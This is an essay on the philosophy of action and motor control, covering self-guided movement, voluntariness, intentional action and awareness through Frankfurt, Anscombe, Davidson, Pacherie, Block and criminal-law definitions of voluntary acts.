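# Intentional action, self-guided movement and awareness of one's own movements

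## Four questions to ask of one movement

A woman walks to the kitchen while she talks to a friend. The door is shut, so she turns the knob, pushes and goes through without breaking off her sentence. "She opened the door" is enough for everyday purposes, but philosophers of action need finer distinctions to study how the things people do differ from the things that happen to them. So do researchers in motor control, who study how a nervous system produces and corrects movement. Both groups can ask at least four questions about the turn of her wrist, and answering one often doesn't settle the others.

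Did she guide the movement? A movement is self-guided when the agent steers it towards an end and would correct it if it went off course, which is roughly what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by guidance. Her hand movement meets this condition, because she would have gripped harder if the knob had stuck. *Action* (Pacherie, 2012), a survey of the philosophy and neuroscience, begins by contrasting different ways an arm might rise. A muscle spasm may have lifted it, somebody may have pulled a string attached to the wrist, or the person may have raised it herself.

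Was it voluntary, in the sense that she could have withheld it or stopped it halfway? Presumably it was, since she would have let go of the knob if her friend had shouted that the floor was wet. Guidance and voluntariness usually occur together, but brain damage seems able to separate them. Pacherie describes patients with "utilization behaviour", who pick up and use whatever lies in front of them whether or not the occasion calls for it. Given three pairs of glasses one after another, such a patient ends up wearing all three at once. He handles each pair correctly, so guidance looks intact, but he seems to have lost the ability to hold back.

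Was it intentional, and under which description? An intentional action is something a person does for a reason or as part of carrying out an intention. The description matters because one event can be described in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On the view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, this person performs only one action. It is intentional if we describe it as switching on a light, but not if we describe it as warning a burglar. Similarly, the woman opens the door intentionally, but if the hinge squeaks and wakes the dog, she does not wake it intentionally. Some philosophers count two actions here instead of one action under two descriptions, though most now agree that little else in the subject depends on the count. Philosophers also disagree about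 whether her action is intentional under the description "turning the knob", since she gives the knob no thought.

It is worth asking about guidance and intention separately because most philosophy has started from human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, takes this difficulty as a reason to examine the simpler forms in their own right.

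What was she aware of? She might have been aware of her purpose, of details such as the angle of her wrist, or only of the fact that she was moving. She might also have been aware of being the author of the movement, which is distinct from the other kinds of awareness.

### From a goal to the muscles

Several stages connect wanting to be in the kitchen with turning the wrist. A plan breaks the goal into steps, one of which is opening the door. For each step, the nervous system selects a motor program, a stored pattern for that kind of movement, and uses current sensory information to set details such as how far to reach and how wide to open the fingers. It sends commands to the muscles and changes them if feedback from the eyes, skin and joints shows that the hand is not where it should be. It also uses a copy of each command to predict the result, which helps keep the movement accurate when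 feedback is slow.

Pacherie groups all this into three levels: the goal with its sequence of steps, the choice of a motor program for each step, and the exact values that the program needs. The levels work largely at the same time, and the line between the upper two shifts with practice. A tennis novice may have to think through every part of a topspin serve. An expert need only intend to hit one, just as nearly any adult need only intend to turn a doorknob.

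Neurological disorders are one good reason to believe in separate levels. People with optic ataxia reach inaccurately and shape the hand wrongly for the object, because they have trouble setting the values. People with ideomotor apraxia reach and grasp well and can describe what a tool is for, but cannot handle it as its function requires. They seem to have lost the motor programs. The patient in three pairs of glasses has working programs and accurate hands. His trouble is at the top level, with goals of his own, and without an object to prompt him he tends towards inertia and apathy.

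### Levels of awareness

Pacherie, drawing on the work of the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, reports that we have less conscious access to each lower level of this hierarchy, and typically none to the lowest. The woman knows that she is going to the kitchen. She may know, dimly, that she is opening a door. She may well be unaware of her hand on the knob, and she could not say how wide her fingers opened before they closed on it, even if she tried to notice.

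So the question "was she aware of what she was doing?" is unclear until someone says which description of her action is meant. Awareness also doesn't always fade from the goal down to the movements that serve it. A person can stand in the kitchen, fully aware that she walked there, with no idea what she came for.

A finer list comes from an earlier model of Pacherie's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. It distinguishes awareness of the goal, awareness of the means, the sense of acting intentionally, the sense of having started the action, and the sense of controlling the situation and the movement. These are a theorist's distinctions, and a person need not have half a dozen separate experiences each time she opens a door. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd has argued that the components are integrated closely enough to count as fused in the total experience of acting.

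Authorship is a separate question because it can vary independently of everything else on the list. Pacherie points out that people often cannot remember what they had intended but still do not disown the action. In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's example of the opposite failure, people using a ouija board move the pointer without being aware that they are the ones moving it. They lack what psychologists call a sense of agency, which is the experience or judgement that one is the author of a movement or its effect.

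### Two things that "conscious" can mean

The word "aware" is also ambiguous. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated two concepts that researchers had been conflating. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block does not think anyone can define this without circularity, so he points to examples such as seeing, hearing and having pains. Feeling the cold of a brass knob against her palm would be another.

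Access consciousness is about use. On Block's definition, a state is access-conscious if, because the person is in it, a representation of its content is

- poised for use as a premise in reasoning,
- poised for the rational control of action, and
- poised for the rational control of speech.

The woman's perception that the door is shut meets all these conditions. She can infer that she needs a free hand, put down her cup, and tell her friend to wait. Block does not treat the speech condition as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states.

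Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" in the definition as a disposition, meaning that the content must be ready for use but need not be in use. So if she could have brought the position of her hand on the knob to mind the moment it became relevant, she may have had access to it even though she never used it.

Block describes an imaginary case of access without experience, based on a real condition. Patients with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, but some guess reliably about a stimulus there when an experimenter makes them guess. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself to guess. This patient just knows that there is an X on his blind side, without any visual experience of it. Block knows of no actual patient like this and claims only that the case is conceivable.

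Block's example of experience without access is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. He thinks she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. This interpretation is open to doubt. If she could have noticed the drill at any moment, then on the dispositional reading of access the noise was arguably already poised for use. Or perhaps she did not experience the noise before noon, although her brain had registered it. Introspection favours Block, as he says, but he grants that it is not conclusive.

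Block's distinction is still disputed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, accept that the concepts differ but deny that they pick out two kinds of consciousness. They hold that a state is conscious only if it has content of a sort that could be experienced and the rest of the system has access to it. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, replied that Block's distinction can be restated in terms of conditions without loss, and that requiring access for all consciousness settles by definition what Block takes to be an open empirical question. Phillips seems to be right about this, because whether there is experience without access is something to find out, and that is harder to do with a vocabulary in which nobody can state the possibility.

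### Attention, report and memory

The woman was attending to her friend. This implies that she was not conscious of the knob only if conscious experience requires attention, and researchers disagree about whether it does. According to Mudrik and colleagues, attention is required on some theories, including global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. On recurrent processing theory, which ties experience to feedback loops within the sensory areas, experience comes first and attention then makes it available for report. Mudrik and colleagues think that both sides oversimplify, since attention acts before, during and after the processes that organise a percept.

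Attention also makes it harder to find out what someone feels. Block notes that when people attend to the feel of the shirt on their neck, what they feel changes. If someone asks the woman whether she feels the knob as she turns it, she will say yes because the question draws her attention to it.

Reporting something takes more than having access to it. A person also needs words for it and has to hold it in mind long enough to speak, so she can fail to report something that was available to her. For this reason, Mudrik and colleagues warn against reading much into experiments in which people fail to report a detail or a change. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block raises a deeper version of the problem. He asks how anyone can separate the neural basis of experience from the neural machinery of the access that people use to report it. An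 experimenter who relies on reports observes the two together.

Another question is whether she remembers the movement. A minute later the friend asks which hand she used, and she has no idea. She may never have known, or she may have known and forgotten. In a laboratory task that Block describes, people see a string of words and count the vowels. Afterwards they can neither recall nor recognise the words, and they cannot guess above chance which ones they saw. But if "reason" was among them, they are more likely than otherwise to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason". So the words left a trace, and people's failure to remember them does not establish that they experienced nothing while counting. Likewise, when experimenters ask people afterwards what they noticed about a movement, a failure to remember does not establish that they were unaware of it at the time.

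### A weak thesis and a strong one

Cases like the doorknob can lead one to think that consciousness matters less to action than people suppose. This idea has a weak form and a strong form.

The weak thesis is that intentional action does not require awareness of each movement. Driving is a common example. A driver changes gear and adjusts the wheel without attending to either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most such automatic actions are sub-routines that serve longer-term intentions. A philosopher who thinks that conscious intentions cause actions can consistently accept the weak thesis if the conscious intention to drive home can activate these routines.

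The strong thesis is that intentional action requires no consciousness at all. It implies the weak thesis, but the weak thesis does not imply it. A choir may be able to sing when any one member is missing, but it cannot sing with nobody there. Similarly, a person who can act without being aware of any one movement may still need to be aware of something. The woman at the door is awake, following a conversation, and knows where she is going, so her case does not show that she could act without consciousness. It only removes one obstacle to the strong thesis, which would be false if people had to be aware of what every finger was doing.

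Davidson went further than the weak thesis. He gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. Davidson thought the cook need not have the relevant beliefs and desires in mind, as long as he would have reasoned from them to adding the spice had he been aware of them. The cook in this example is unaware of his purpose as well as his movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that few would accept that all of our actions might be like this, and that philosophers rarely say how many could be, or whether the agent must at least be able to access the attitudes he isn't aware of. Even so, the cook is conscious, and can presumably see the pot and smell the stew.

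The strong thesis requires an example of an agent who acts intentionally while consciousness is absent. The nearest candidates in this literature are epileptic patients observed by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and discussed by Block. When a seizure comes on while they are walking, driving or playing the piano, they carry on mechanically, with, "it is said", no consciousness whatever. Both the absence of consciousness and the presence of intentional action are open to doubt. Block himself adds the hedge "it is said", and a patient who cannot report an experience afterwards may have had one and forgotten it. It is also unclear whether the driving is still intentional once it has become mechanical, or whether the patient is only completing a routine that he began intentionally before the seizure. John Searle took the loss of flexibility and creativity in these patients as evidence of what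 consciousness is for.

Block's reply to that inference also bears on the strong thesis. If a patient has lost both experience and access, the stiffness of his behaviour might be due to the missing access alone, so we can't conclude that the missing experience caused it. "No consciousness at all" therefore covers two claims that need separate evidence. One is that an agent could act intentionally without any experience. The other is that an agent could do so with no content available for reasoning and the rational control of action. The second claim is much harder to believe, because acting for a reason seems to involve that kind of availability.

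## What makes a movement voluntary and self-guided

Acting for a reason may require that some content be available for reasoning, but much of what creatures do isn't done for a reason in any demanding sense. A spider walking across a floor is doing something, whether or not it deliberates. Frankfurt used this observation against the leading theory of action of his day. In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), he argues that the movements an agent makes differ from those that merely happen to her because she guides them while they are going on.

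### Why the causes do not settle it

Frankfurt opposes the causal theory of action, which holds that a bodily movement is an action if and only if it has causes of the right kind. In Davidson's version, the best known, the cause of an intentional action is a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that flipping the switch will give him some. Other versions make the cause an intention or a plan. Frankfurt accepts that actions have causes, as other events do, but denies that any particular kind of causal history is part of what makes something an action.

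Frankfurt's complaint is partly that a theory that mentions only what came before the movement leaves out how the agent is related to her body while it moves. He thought this relation was the most obvious mark of action. Someone who raises her arm is connected with the movement for as long as it lasts, which she isn't if the arm rises in a spasm. On a purely historical theory, she could lose all connection with her arm at the moment the action began and still be acting. He also argues that if an action and a spasm differ only in their histories, a person can know that she is acting only by working it out from how the movement came about, not by being aware of what is happening now.

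It isn't clear that these objections apply to Davidson. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* point out that an intention can sustain an action after it begins. A swimmer crossing the Channel keeps swimming because she intends to cross it, and if she gives up that intention, she climbs aboard the boat. The notes also suggest that we tell events apart by their causes and effects. If so, an action and a spasm with different causes differ in themselves. The first reply seems better to me, since it shows that a causal theory can include causes that operate during the movement.

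Frankfurt's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks that whatever antecedents a theorist specifies, somebody can describe a case where they produce a mere bodily movement. The best-known example is Davidson's own. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement that they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Frankfurt's milder example, a man at a party means to spill his drink as a signal to his fellow robbers, but the prospect makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills.

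In Davidson's version of the case, the climber never chose to loosen his hold, so a theorist who holds that actions must come from intentions can reply that he had no intention to let go. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci retells the story with a climber who has already formed that intention and then loses her grip through nerves. She still lets go by accident, but the theorist can no longer reply that the intention was missing.

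A popular solution is to build a more detailed plan into the intention. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man meant to kill his enemy and his shot did lead to the death, but he planned to do it with the bullet. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser therefore require the action to follow the agent's plan. Di Nucci replies that one can always devise a new accident to fit a more detailed plan. If the plan was for the bullet to hit the victim in the chest, she could be wearing a bullet-proof vest, and the impact could throw her onto a knife. In his most extreme case, the bullet takes exactly the path the gunman planned, but only because an invisible superhero caught it halfway and steered it there.

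Markus Schlosser argued that the climber's intention doesn't cause the movement in virtue of its content, because it works through nervousness, which isn't about anything. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that a person who kicks a ball also makes many small leg movements that her wish to kick it doesn't represent. As Di Nucci notes, Schlosser can answer that kicking the ball is intentional even though lifting the leg by exactly twelve centimetres isn't. A problem with this answer is that the player, if asked, would hardly deny that she had meant to move her leg.

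Di Nucci argues that all of these cases lack control. The climber has lost control of his hands, and nobody controls a herd of pigs. He concludes that the causal theory is false, because a movement can have the right causes without the control that action needs. I think this is too quick, because a causal theorist could accept that control is necessary and explain it as causation that continues throughout the movement. Di Nucci allows that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms. He rejects the idea that the causes must be mental states with just the right content, which is a narrower dispute than the one Frankfurt began.

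### Guidance, and who provides it

Frankfurt's positive account starts from purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when something is ready to adjust its course to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. He also requires that whatever explains the interference does not explain the adjustment. A hand that grips harder when a doorknob is stiff meets this requirement, because a separate mechanism adjusts the grip. A stream that rises and flows round a fallen log does not, because the log explains both the obstruction and the detour, and no separate mechanism keeps the stream on its way to the sea.

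A movement can be guided even if the mechanism that guides it never intervenes. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under his guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Likewise, a reach for a cup may go so smoothly that it never needs correcting, and still be guided. So guidance depends on what would happen if the movement went wrong, which a film of the movement often wouldn't show.

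Purposive movement is not always the agent's own. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen in a controlled way, only as far as the light requires, but she doesn't widen them. According to Frankfurt, this is because the guidance comes from a mechanism in her with which she cannot be identified. A movement is an action only if the person guides it, rather than just a part of her.

He then defines two terms that are easy to confuse. He uses "intentional movement" for purposive movement that the agent herself guides, and he says that all action is intentional movement. "Intentional action" is narrower and covers only what an agent undertakes more or less deliberately or self-consciously, because she intends to do it. Someone who shifts in her chair while reading makes an intentional movement but may well perform no intentional action. "Self-guided movement" is a less confusing name for the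 wider class.

The spider belongs in the wider class. Frankfurt compares a spider making its way along the ground with one whose legs go through similar motions because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. The first spider moves its legs, while the second has its legs moved for it. The same contrast holds between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm goes up on a string. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* turn this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

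1. Some of a spider's movements are its own doing and others merely happen to it.
2. The contrast between doing and merely undergoing is the same in people as in spiders.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and it cannot explain it in people either.

Frankfurt's argument assumes that spiders lack intentions, but *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure of this and points to research on spider cognition. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* will take a long detour to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, which looks a little like following a plan. Frankfurt could use a simpler animal as his example. But the simpler the animal, the less obvious it is that the contrast in its life is the same as the contrast in ours, and his argument depends mostly on that premise. A causal theorist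 may say that people and spiders share a contrast between guided and unguided movement, but that only people have a second contrast, between what they do for reasons and everything else. Frankfurt's argument would then be right about the first contrast but have no bearing on the second.

Part of the disagreement is about what a theory of action should explain. Speaks (2009), in *What is a theory of intentional action?*, lists five candidates, including actions done for a reason, actions that the agent does self-consciously and deliberately, and actions that the agent guides. A spider's walk qualifies if the theory is about guidance, but not if it is about self-conscious deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the spider's walk a low-level type of active doing, and contrasts it with coughs, sneezes and blushes, in which the agent is usually passive. Rigato (2019), in *From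 My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, sets a much stricter standard, on which proper action begins when the agent intervenes between her mental states and her movement by exercising a power to form intentions. Anyone who adopts that standard still needs a term for what a spider does when it walks by itself but not when strings move its legs.

### Why a thermostat is not an agent

An engineer would recognise Frankfurt's mechanism as a feedback loop. The loop has a goal state, *r*, and a sensor that measures the current state, *y*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

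*e* = *r* − *y*

The loop then applies a correction that reduces the error, and measures again. In the simplest continuous case, the correction is proportional to the error, *u* = *Ke*, where *K* sets how strongly the loop reacts. If a hand is drifting four centimetres to the left of a cup, the correction pushes it to the right, and the push weakens as the hand gets closer to the cup. If someone bumps the elbow, the error grows and so does the correction.

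A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a goal and usually corrects the difference by switching the heating on or off. With a goal of 20 degrees and a room at 17, the error is 3 and the boiler runs. The pupil also works by a feedback loop, widening or narrowing in response to the light reaching the retina and so changing how much light gets in. Both loops fit Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour. But if a feedback loop were enough for agency, a house with a thermostat would be an agent, and people would be acting whenever their pupils adjusted to the light. The guidance must also be the agent's own, and Frankfurt says very little about what makes it so.

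He also can't simply say that the pupil's mechanism is cut off from the person's mind. Mathôt and Van der Stigchel (2015), in *New Light on the Mind's Eye*, review experiments in which the pupil's response to light depended on whether people were aware of a bright stimulus, whether they were attending to it, and even whether they were thinking about it. When someone intends to look at something bright, the nervous system prepares the constriction together with the eye movement, before the eyes move. A few people can apparently change their pupil size at will. In 1895 the neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev described a woman of thirty-seven who could repeatedly dilate her right pupil. For most of us, though, these influences are side effects. A person who intends to look at a lamp isn't trying to make her pupils smaller, and she couldn't correct the constriction if it went wrong.

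Several philosophers have tried to supply what Frankfurt left out. Tyler Burge defines primitive agency as behaviour that an individual produces through its central capacities for coordinating its parts, and that serves the individual's needs. A spider's walk qualifies, and Burge also includes the swimming of some single-celled animals. The pupil's response to light does not qualify, because a single subsystem produces it. Nor does a thermostat's behaviour, because a thermostat has no needs of its own and no body to coordinate. The account is attractive for the case of the spider on strings, whose legs move without any coordination on its part. It is less helpful for deciding which coordinated responses are the individual's. A startled person blinks, hunches her shoulders and bends her knees in one organised pattern, but it would be odd to call that something she did.

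Denis Buehler asks which psychological capacity could constitute an individual's guidance of something. In his example, a macaque searches bushes for raspberries, directing its visual attention from one place to the next until it finds them. A bright object then appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention. The macaque guided its attention during the search, but not when the object captured it. In mammals like the macaque, Buehler identifies guidance with the work of a central executive system, which keeps a goal in mind, allocates limited resources to it, switches between tasks and inhibits distracting responses. Neither the pupil's loop nor the thermostat has such a system. Startle is no longer a difficulty either, because it happens before the executive system can take part. The account has difficulty with spiders and with movements so practised that they hardly seem to involve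 executive control. Buehler thinks the jumping spider guides its legs too, so he needs a more general notion of guidance, of which guidance by the executive system is only one example.

Joshua Shepherd starts from control, which he treats as a matter of degree. An agent has control over a kind of behaviour to the extent that she can repeatedly make it match her plan across a wide range of circumstances. This helps with deviant chains. If the wind, the climber's mood or his tiredness were slightly different, nerves would in many cases make him freeze or grip the rope more tightly. His letting go matches what he wanted only by luck, so it isn't an exercise of control. The same is true of the gunman with a superhero, whose shots would go astray without the superhero. A good thermostat also succeeds across a wide range of circumstances, but Shepherd's account excludes it because the account applies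 only to agents who already have goals or intentions.

These answers are partly compatible. Burge and Buehler mainly explain whose guidance it is, while Shepherd explains when success is due to control and when to luck. One could accept Buehler's account of a macaque's guidance and use Shepherd's test to tell whether a particular movement was an exercise of that guidance.

### When someone else moves your arm

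Lieke Asma thinks guidance theories fail at a more basic level. Suppose a physiotherapist is moving a man's arm up and down. Her grip is loose enough for him to stop the arm whenever he likes, and he is ready to stop it if it hurts. Like the driver coasting downhill, he is ready and able to intervene effectively, but the physiotherapist is moving the arm.

Guidance theorists have added conditions to the basic theory, and Asma argues that none of them excludes this case without bringing mental causes back in. Jing Zhu says that the agent must also intend the movement, but the patient may intend his arm to go up and down and still let her do the moving. Di Nucci elsewhere requires that the agent could reasonably be expected to know, or find out, what he is doing, but the patient knows that his arm is moving. Bill Pollard says that an agent's habits are part of his nature, which makes habitual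 movements his own. If the patient has been coming every week for years, being moved in this way could be effortless, familiar and part of his personal history. Pollard would say that the habit isn't what moves the arm, but Asma asks how he can say so without an account of what it is for something in the agent to produce the movement.

A natural reply, drawing on Pacherie's work on motor control, is that the patient's own motor system isn't sending the commands that lift the arm, whereas in an action it would be. Asma responds with a dilemma. If the agent has no access to the contents of these motor processes, she sees no reason to say that he is acting when they operate. If he has access to them, they look like unconscious mental states that cause the action, and the guidance theory has become a causal theory.

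I don't think the dilemma is fatal. Burge and Buehler are trying to explain when processes the agent knows nothing about constitute his guiding a movement, and if either succeeds, the explanation won't depend on the agent's access to each process. But Asma's example shows that Frankfurt gave too much weight to readiness to intervene. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal is ready and able to intervene, but the learner is driving. Guiding a movement requires steering it towards an end as well as being ready to correct it. The patient does no steering, because the physiotherapist determines both the path and the purpose of the movement. The coasting driver is then a borderline case. We count him as driving partly because he set the car on its course and nobody else is steering.

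Asma also turns one of Frankfurt's objections against him. He criticised causal theorists for locating the difference between action and mere movement outside the movement, but a mechanism that is ready to intervene and never does is also outside the movement. Following Anscombe, she proposes that the difference lies in the agent's knowledge of what she is doing and why. This may be a good account of human action, but it is not much help in explaining the movements of spiders, which were half of Frankfurt's reason for seeking a different account.

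### Starting, withholding and stopping

Guidance concerns how a movement goes, and voluntariness concerns whether it happens at all. A movement is voluntary, in the sense that matters here, when the agent can directly start, withhold and stop it. Someone who straps her leg to a chair to prevent it from kicking controls it only indirectly, as she might prevent a door from slamming by wedging it.

A person can have some of the three abilities without the others. The patients who put on pair after pair of glasses suggest that someone can keep her guidance while losing the ability to withhold. Panic may briefly have a similar effect on healthy people. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of intentionality*, describes a hiker who turns and runs when a bear emerges from behind a bush. The appraisal of danger creates a motor urge, which causes movement unless something inhibits it, and a strong emotion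 can do this before executive control can intervene. Afterwards she may say that she was desperate to get to safety. Carruthers thinks she is wrong, because the action was neither intentional nor goal-directed. He may be right that she had no intention, but it is harder to accept that her flight was not goal-directed if she swerves round trees and keeps the bear behind her, since we recognise guidance by such adjustments. She couldn't withhold the start of her flight, but she seems to be guiding the rest of it, and could perhaps stop a few seconds later.

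The word "can" also causes difficulty. In an earlier argument, from 1969, Frankfurt imagined a man who does something of his own accord while somebody else stands by, ready to force him if he wavers. He never wavers, so the other person never interferes. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this argument is incompatible with Frankfurt's account of guidance. On that account, guidance consists in what the agent would do if the movement went off course, and the person standing by has changed what would happen then. Voluntariness has the same problem, since the man appears to act voluntarily yet could not have stopped. One reply is to treat the ability to stop as a disposition, like fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if it fell, and the man may still have the ability to stop, though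 somebody could prevent him from using it.

### Hard cases

The knee jerk is the easiest case of a movement that isn't voluntary. The doctor's hammer stretches a tendon, a signal goes to the spinal cord and back, and the thigh muscle contracts. This circuit ordinarily helps keep the muscle at a suitable length, so it is a control loop, but one run by part of the patient rather than by the patient herself. She cannot start the reflex without a tap or a stretch, or stop it once the hammer lands. She can make the jerk larger by hooking her fingers together and pulling, but that doesn't make it voluntary. An onlooker might not be able to tell the jerk from a kick she makes on purpose.

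Whether a blink is voluntary depends on the kind of blink. If a fly heads for someone's eye, the lid closes before she can stop it. She also blinks every few seconds without noticing, and she can hold these blinks back only for a while. When she blinks twice to signal to a friend across the room, she starts, times and guides the movement herself.

Breathing shows most clearly that a movement can be voluntary without being self-guided. Circuits in the brainstem adjust the depth and rate of breathing to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, even during sleep. A woman absorbed in a book isn't guiding her breathing, but it is voluntary by the definition above because she could hold the next breath, take it early or stop halfway through. As with the arm in the physiotherapist's hands, she could take over at any moment but hasn't. A singer, by contrast, guides each breath towards the end of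 a phrase and would correct it if she were running short. Some guidance theorists say that an agent must be able to stop a movement altogether for it to be an action. By that standard, even the singer's breathing isn't an action, since she can't give up breathing. Asma sensibly suggests asking whether the agent can stop what she is doing under a particular description. Nobody can stop breathing for good, but a person who is breathing in and out every ten seconds can stop breathing at that rate.

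Tics are hard to classify for a different reason. Many people with tics report an urge that builds until they give in to it. They can hold a tic back for a time, with growing discomfort, but not indefinitely. Some say that they perform the movement to relieve the urge, while others say that it simply happens. So a tic may be partly voluntary, and it doesn't seem to belong with either the knee jerk or the signal across the room. Voluntariness in this sense has degrees, and it can vary within one person over an afternoon.

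A man waiting for a train drums his fingers on his suitcase without noticing. Brian O'Shaughnessy called such movements sub-intentional acts, and his own examples include idle movements of the tongue in the mouth. He held that they are acts, because the person is active in them and they don't merely happen to him, but that they are not intentional under any description. The man isn't drumming to pass the time, annoy his neighbour or achieve anything else.

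He doesn't know that his fingers are moving, but he may still be guiding them. They keep a rhythm, and if one slips off the edge of the case, he will probably bring it back without noticing that either. The only end here is to keep the pattern going, but that may be enough for guidance. As for voluntariness, he can stop at once when somebody asks him to, but it is less clear whether he could have withheld the movement. He had the capacity to do so, but nothing prompted him to use it because he was unaware of the movement.

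The case matters because on the dominant view, which goes back to Davidson, every action is intentional under some description. Hornett (2024), in *Are there subintentional actions?*, gives the examples of fiddling with one's hair and adjusting one's posture, and explains that they are direct counterexamples to this view if they really are sub-intentional actions. Defenders of the view have to say that the drumming is not an action, or find a description under which it is intentional. "Drumming my fingers" is the obvious candidate, but the man would deny that he meant to do it. If O'Shaughnessy is right, Frankfurt doesn't need spiders to separate self-guided movement from intentional action, because everyday human movements provide plenty of examples.

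### What the criminal law counts as voluntary

Criminal lawyers have also had to distinguish voluntary movements from involuntary ones. *Is there an act requirement in the criminal law?* describes a traditional common-law view that defines voluntary acts by volition, or willing. James Fitzjames Stephen, the Victorian judge, defined a voluntary act as a motion that has some object and is accompanied or preceded by volition. Arnold Loewy says that the muscular contraction must be willed. If "willed" means that the person had that contraction in mind, almost no movement would count as voluntary, since most people couldn't name the muscles they use to turn a doorknob.

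The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drew up as a pattern for state legislatures, takes another route. Section 2.01 makes liability depend on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on failing to do something of which the person was physically capable. It doesn't define a voluntary act outright. Instead it lists movements that are not voluntary:

- reflexes and convulsions,
- movements during unconsciousness or sleep,
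- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion, and
- any other movement that does not come from "the effort or determination of the actor, either conscious or habitual".

The Code only implies that habitual movements are voluntary. The last item on its list of involuntary movements does not cover those that result from habitual effort or determination. By this standard, the woman who turned the doorknob while talking acted voluntarily, whether or not she thought about the knob. The man drumming on his suitcase probably did too, if drumming is a habit of his. Hawaii's statute has no such list. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-201*, the statute defines a voluntary act in general terms, chiefly by the defendant's effort and determination, and its drafters meant this wording to exclude almost the same movements.

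New York's wording is different. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms* defines a voluntary act as a bodily movement "performed consciously as a result of effort or determination", and does not mention habit. On a strict reading, a driver who changes gear without noticing has not done so voluntarily, which can hardly be what the legislators wanted. "Consciously" presumably means that the person was conscious at the time, or was conscious of the larger thing she was doing, but the text leaves that open.

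The law's boundary also differs from Frankfurt's. The Code requires only that the conduct include a voluntary act, so a driver who has a seizure and hits a pedestrian may still be liable if he took the wheel knowing that a seizure was likely, because setting off was voluntary. The Code also does not count movements during sleep as voluntary, however well the sleeper guides them. A sleepwalker who goes round a chair and opens a door has guided her movements, by any ordinary test, without performing a voluntary act in law.

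## What makes an action intentional, and whether the agent must know of it

A woman who opens a door on her way to the kitchen could say why she is opening it, but a sleepwalker opening the same door could not. Anscombe based her account of intentional action on this difference. In *Intention* (1957), a short book that much later work either develops or attacks, she proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a particular sense, as a request for the agent's reason for acting. "Why did you sneeze?" is usually a request only for a cause, such as pepper.

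An agent can refuse the question by saying that the movement was involuntary, or by saying "I was not aware I was doing that". A man sawing a plank can truthfully give the second reply about some descriptions of what he is doing but not others. He knows that he is sawing a plank, but may not know that it belongs to Smith or that the saw is squeaking. On Anscombe's test, he is then sawing a plank intentionally but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

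Someone who answers the question "Why?" with "for no particular reason" still accepts that the question applies. Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money you have in your pocket. So a woman who knows she is doodling, but has no purpose in it, is doodling intentionally. A man who drums on his suitcase without noticing is not drumming intentionally, because he would say that he wasn't aware of it.

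### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps water into the tank that supplies a house. Somebody has poisoned the source, and the people in the house lead a murderous regime. Suppose the man knows this and wants them dead. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he will say that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer describes what he is doing more broadly, and each step is his means to the next. Anscombe holds that he performs one action, which is intentional under all four descriptions. The pump also clicks rhythmically, but if he hasn't noticed the clicking, he isn't making it intentionally.

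She then changes the story so that the man has found out about the poison but doesn't care about it, because he is only doing his usual job for his usual pay. By her test, he is not poisoning the household intentionally, although he knows he is poisoning it. (He may still be to blame for their deaths.) Knowing that you are doing something is therefore not enough for doing it intentionally, though it is harder to say whether it is necessary.

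### Reasons as causes

Davidson agreed with Anscombe that people act intentionally when they act for reasons, but disagreed about how a reason explains an action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that a person's reason for acting, which consists of a belief and a desire (or other "pro attitude", such as valuing something), must cause the action as well as make sense of it.

Pacherie sets out Davidson's argument that the reasons for which someone acts must cause the action, not just make sense of it. People often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose a man is fond of his rich aunt and also hopes for a legacy. Both attitudes would make sense of a visit, but perhaps he went only out of fondness. Davidson challenged his opponents to say what makes this true, if not that the fondness caused the visit and the hope of money didn't. This argument did much to make the causal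 theory dominant, though deviant causal chains remain a difficulty for the theory.

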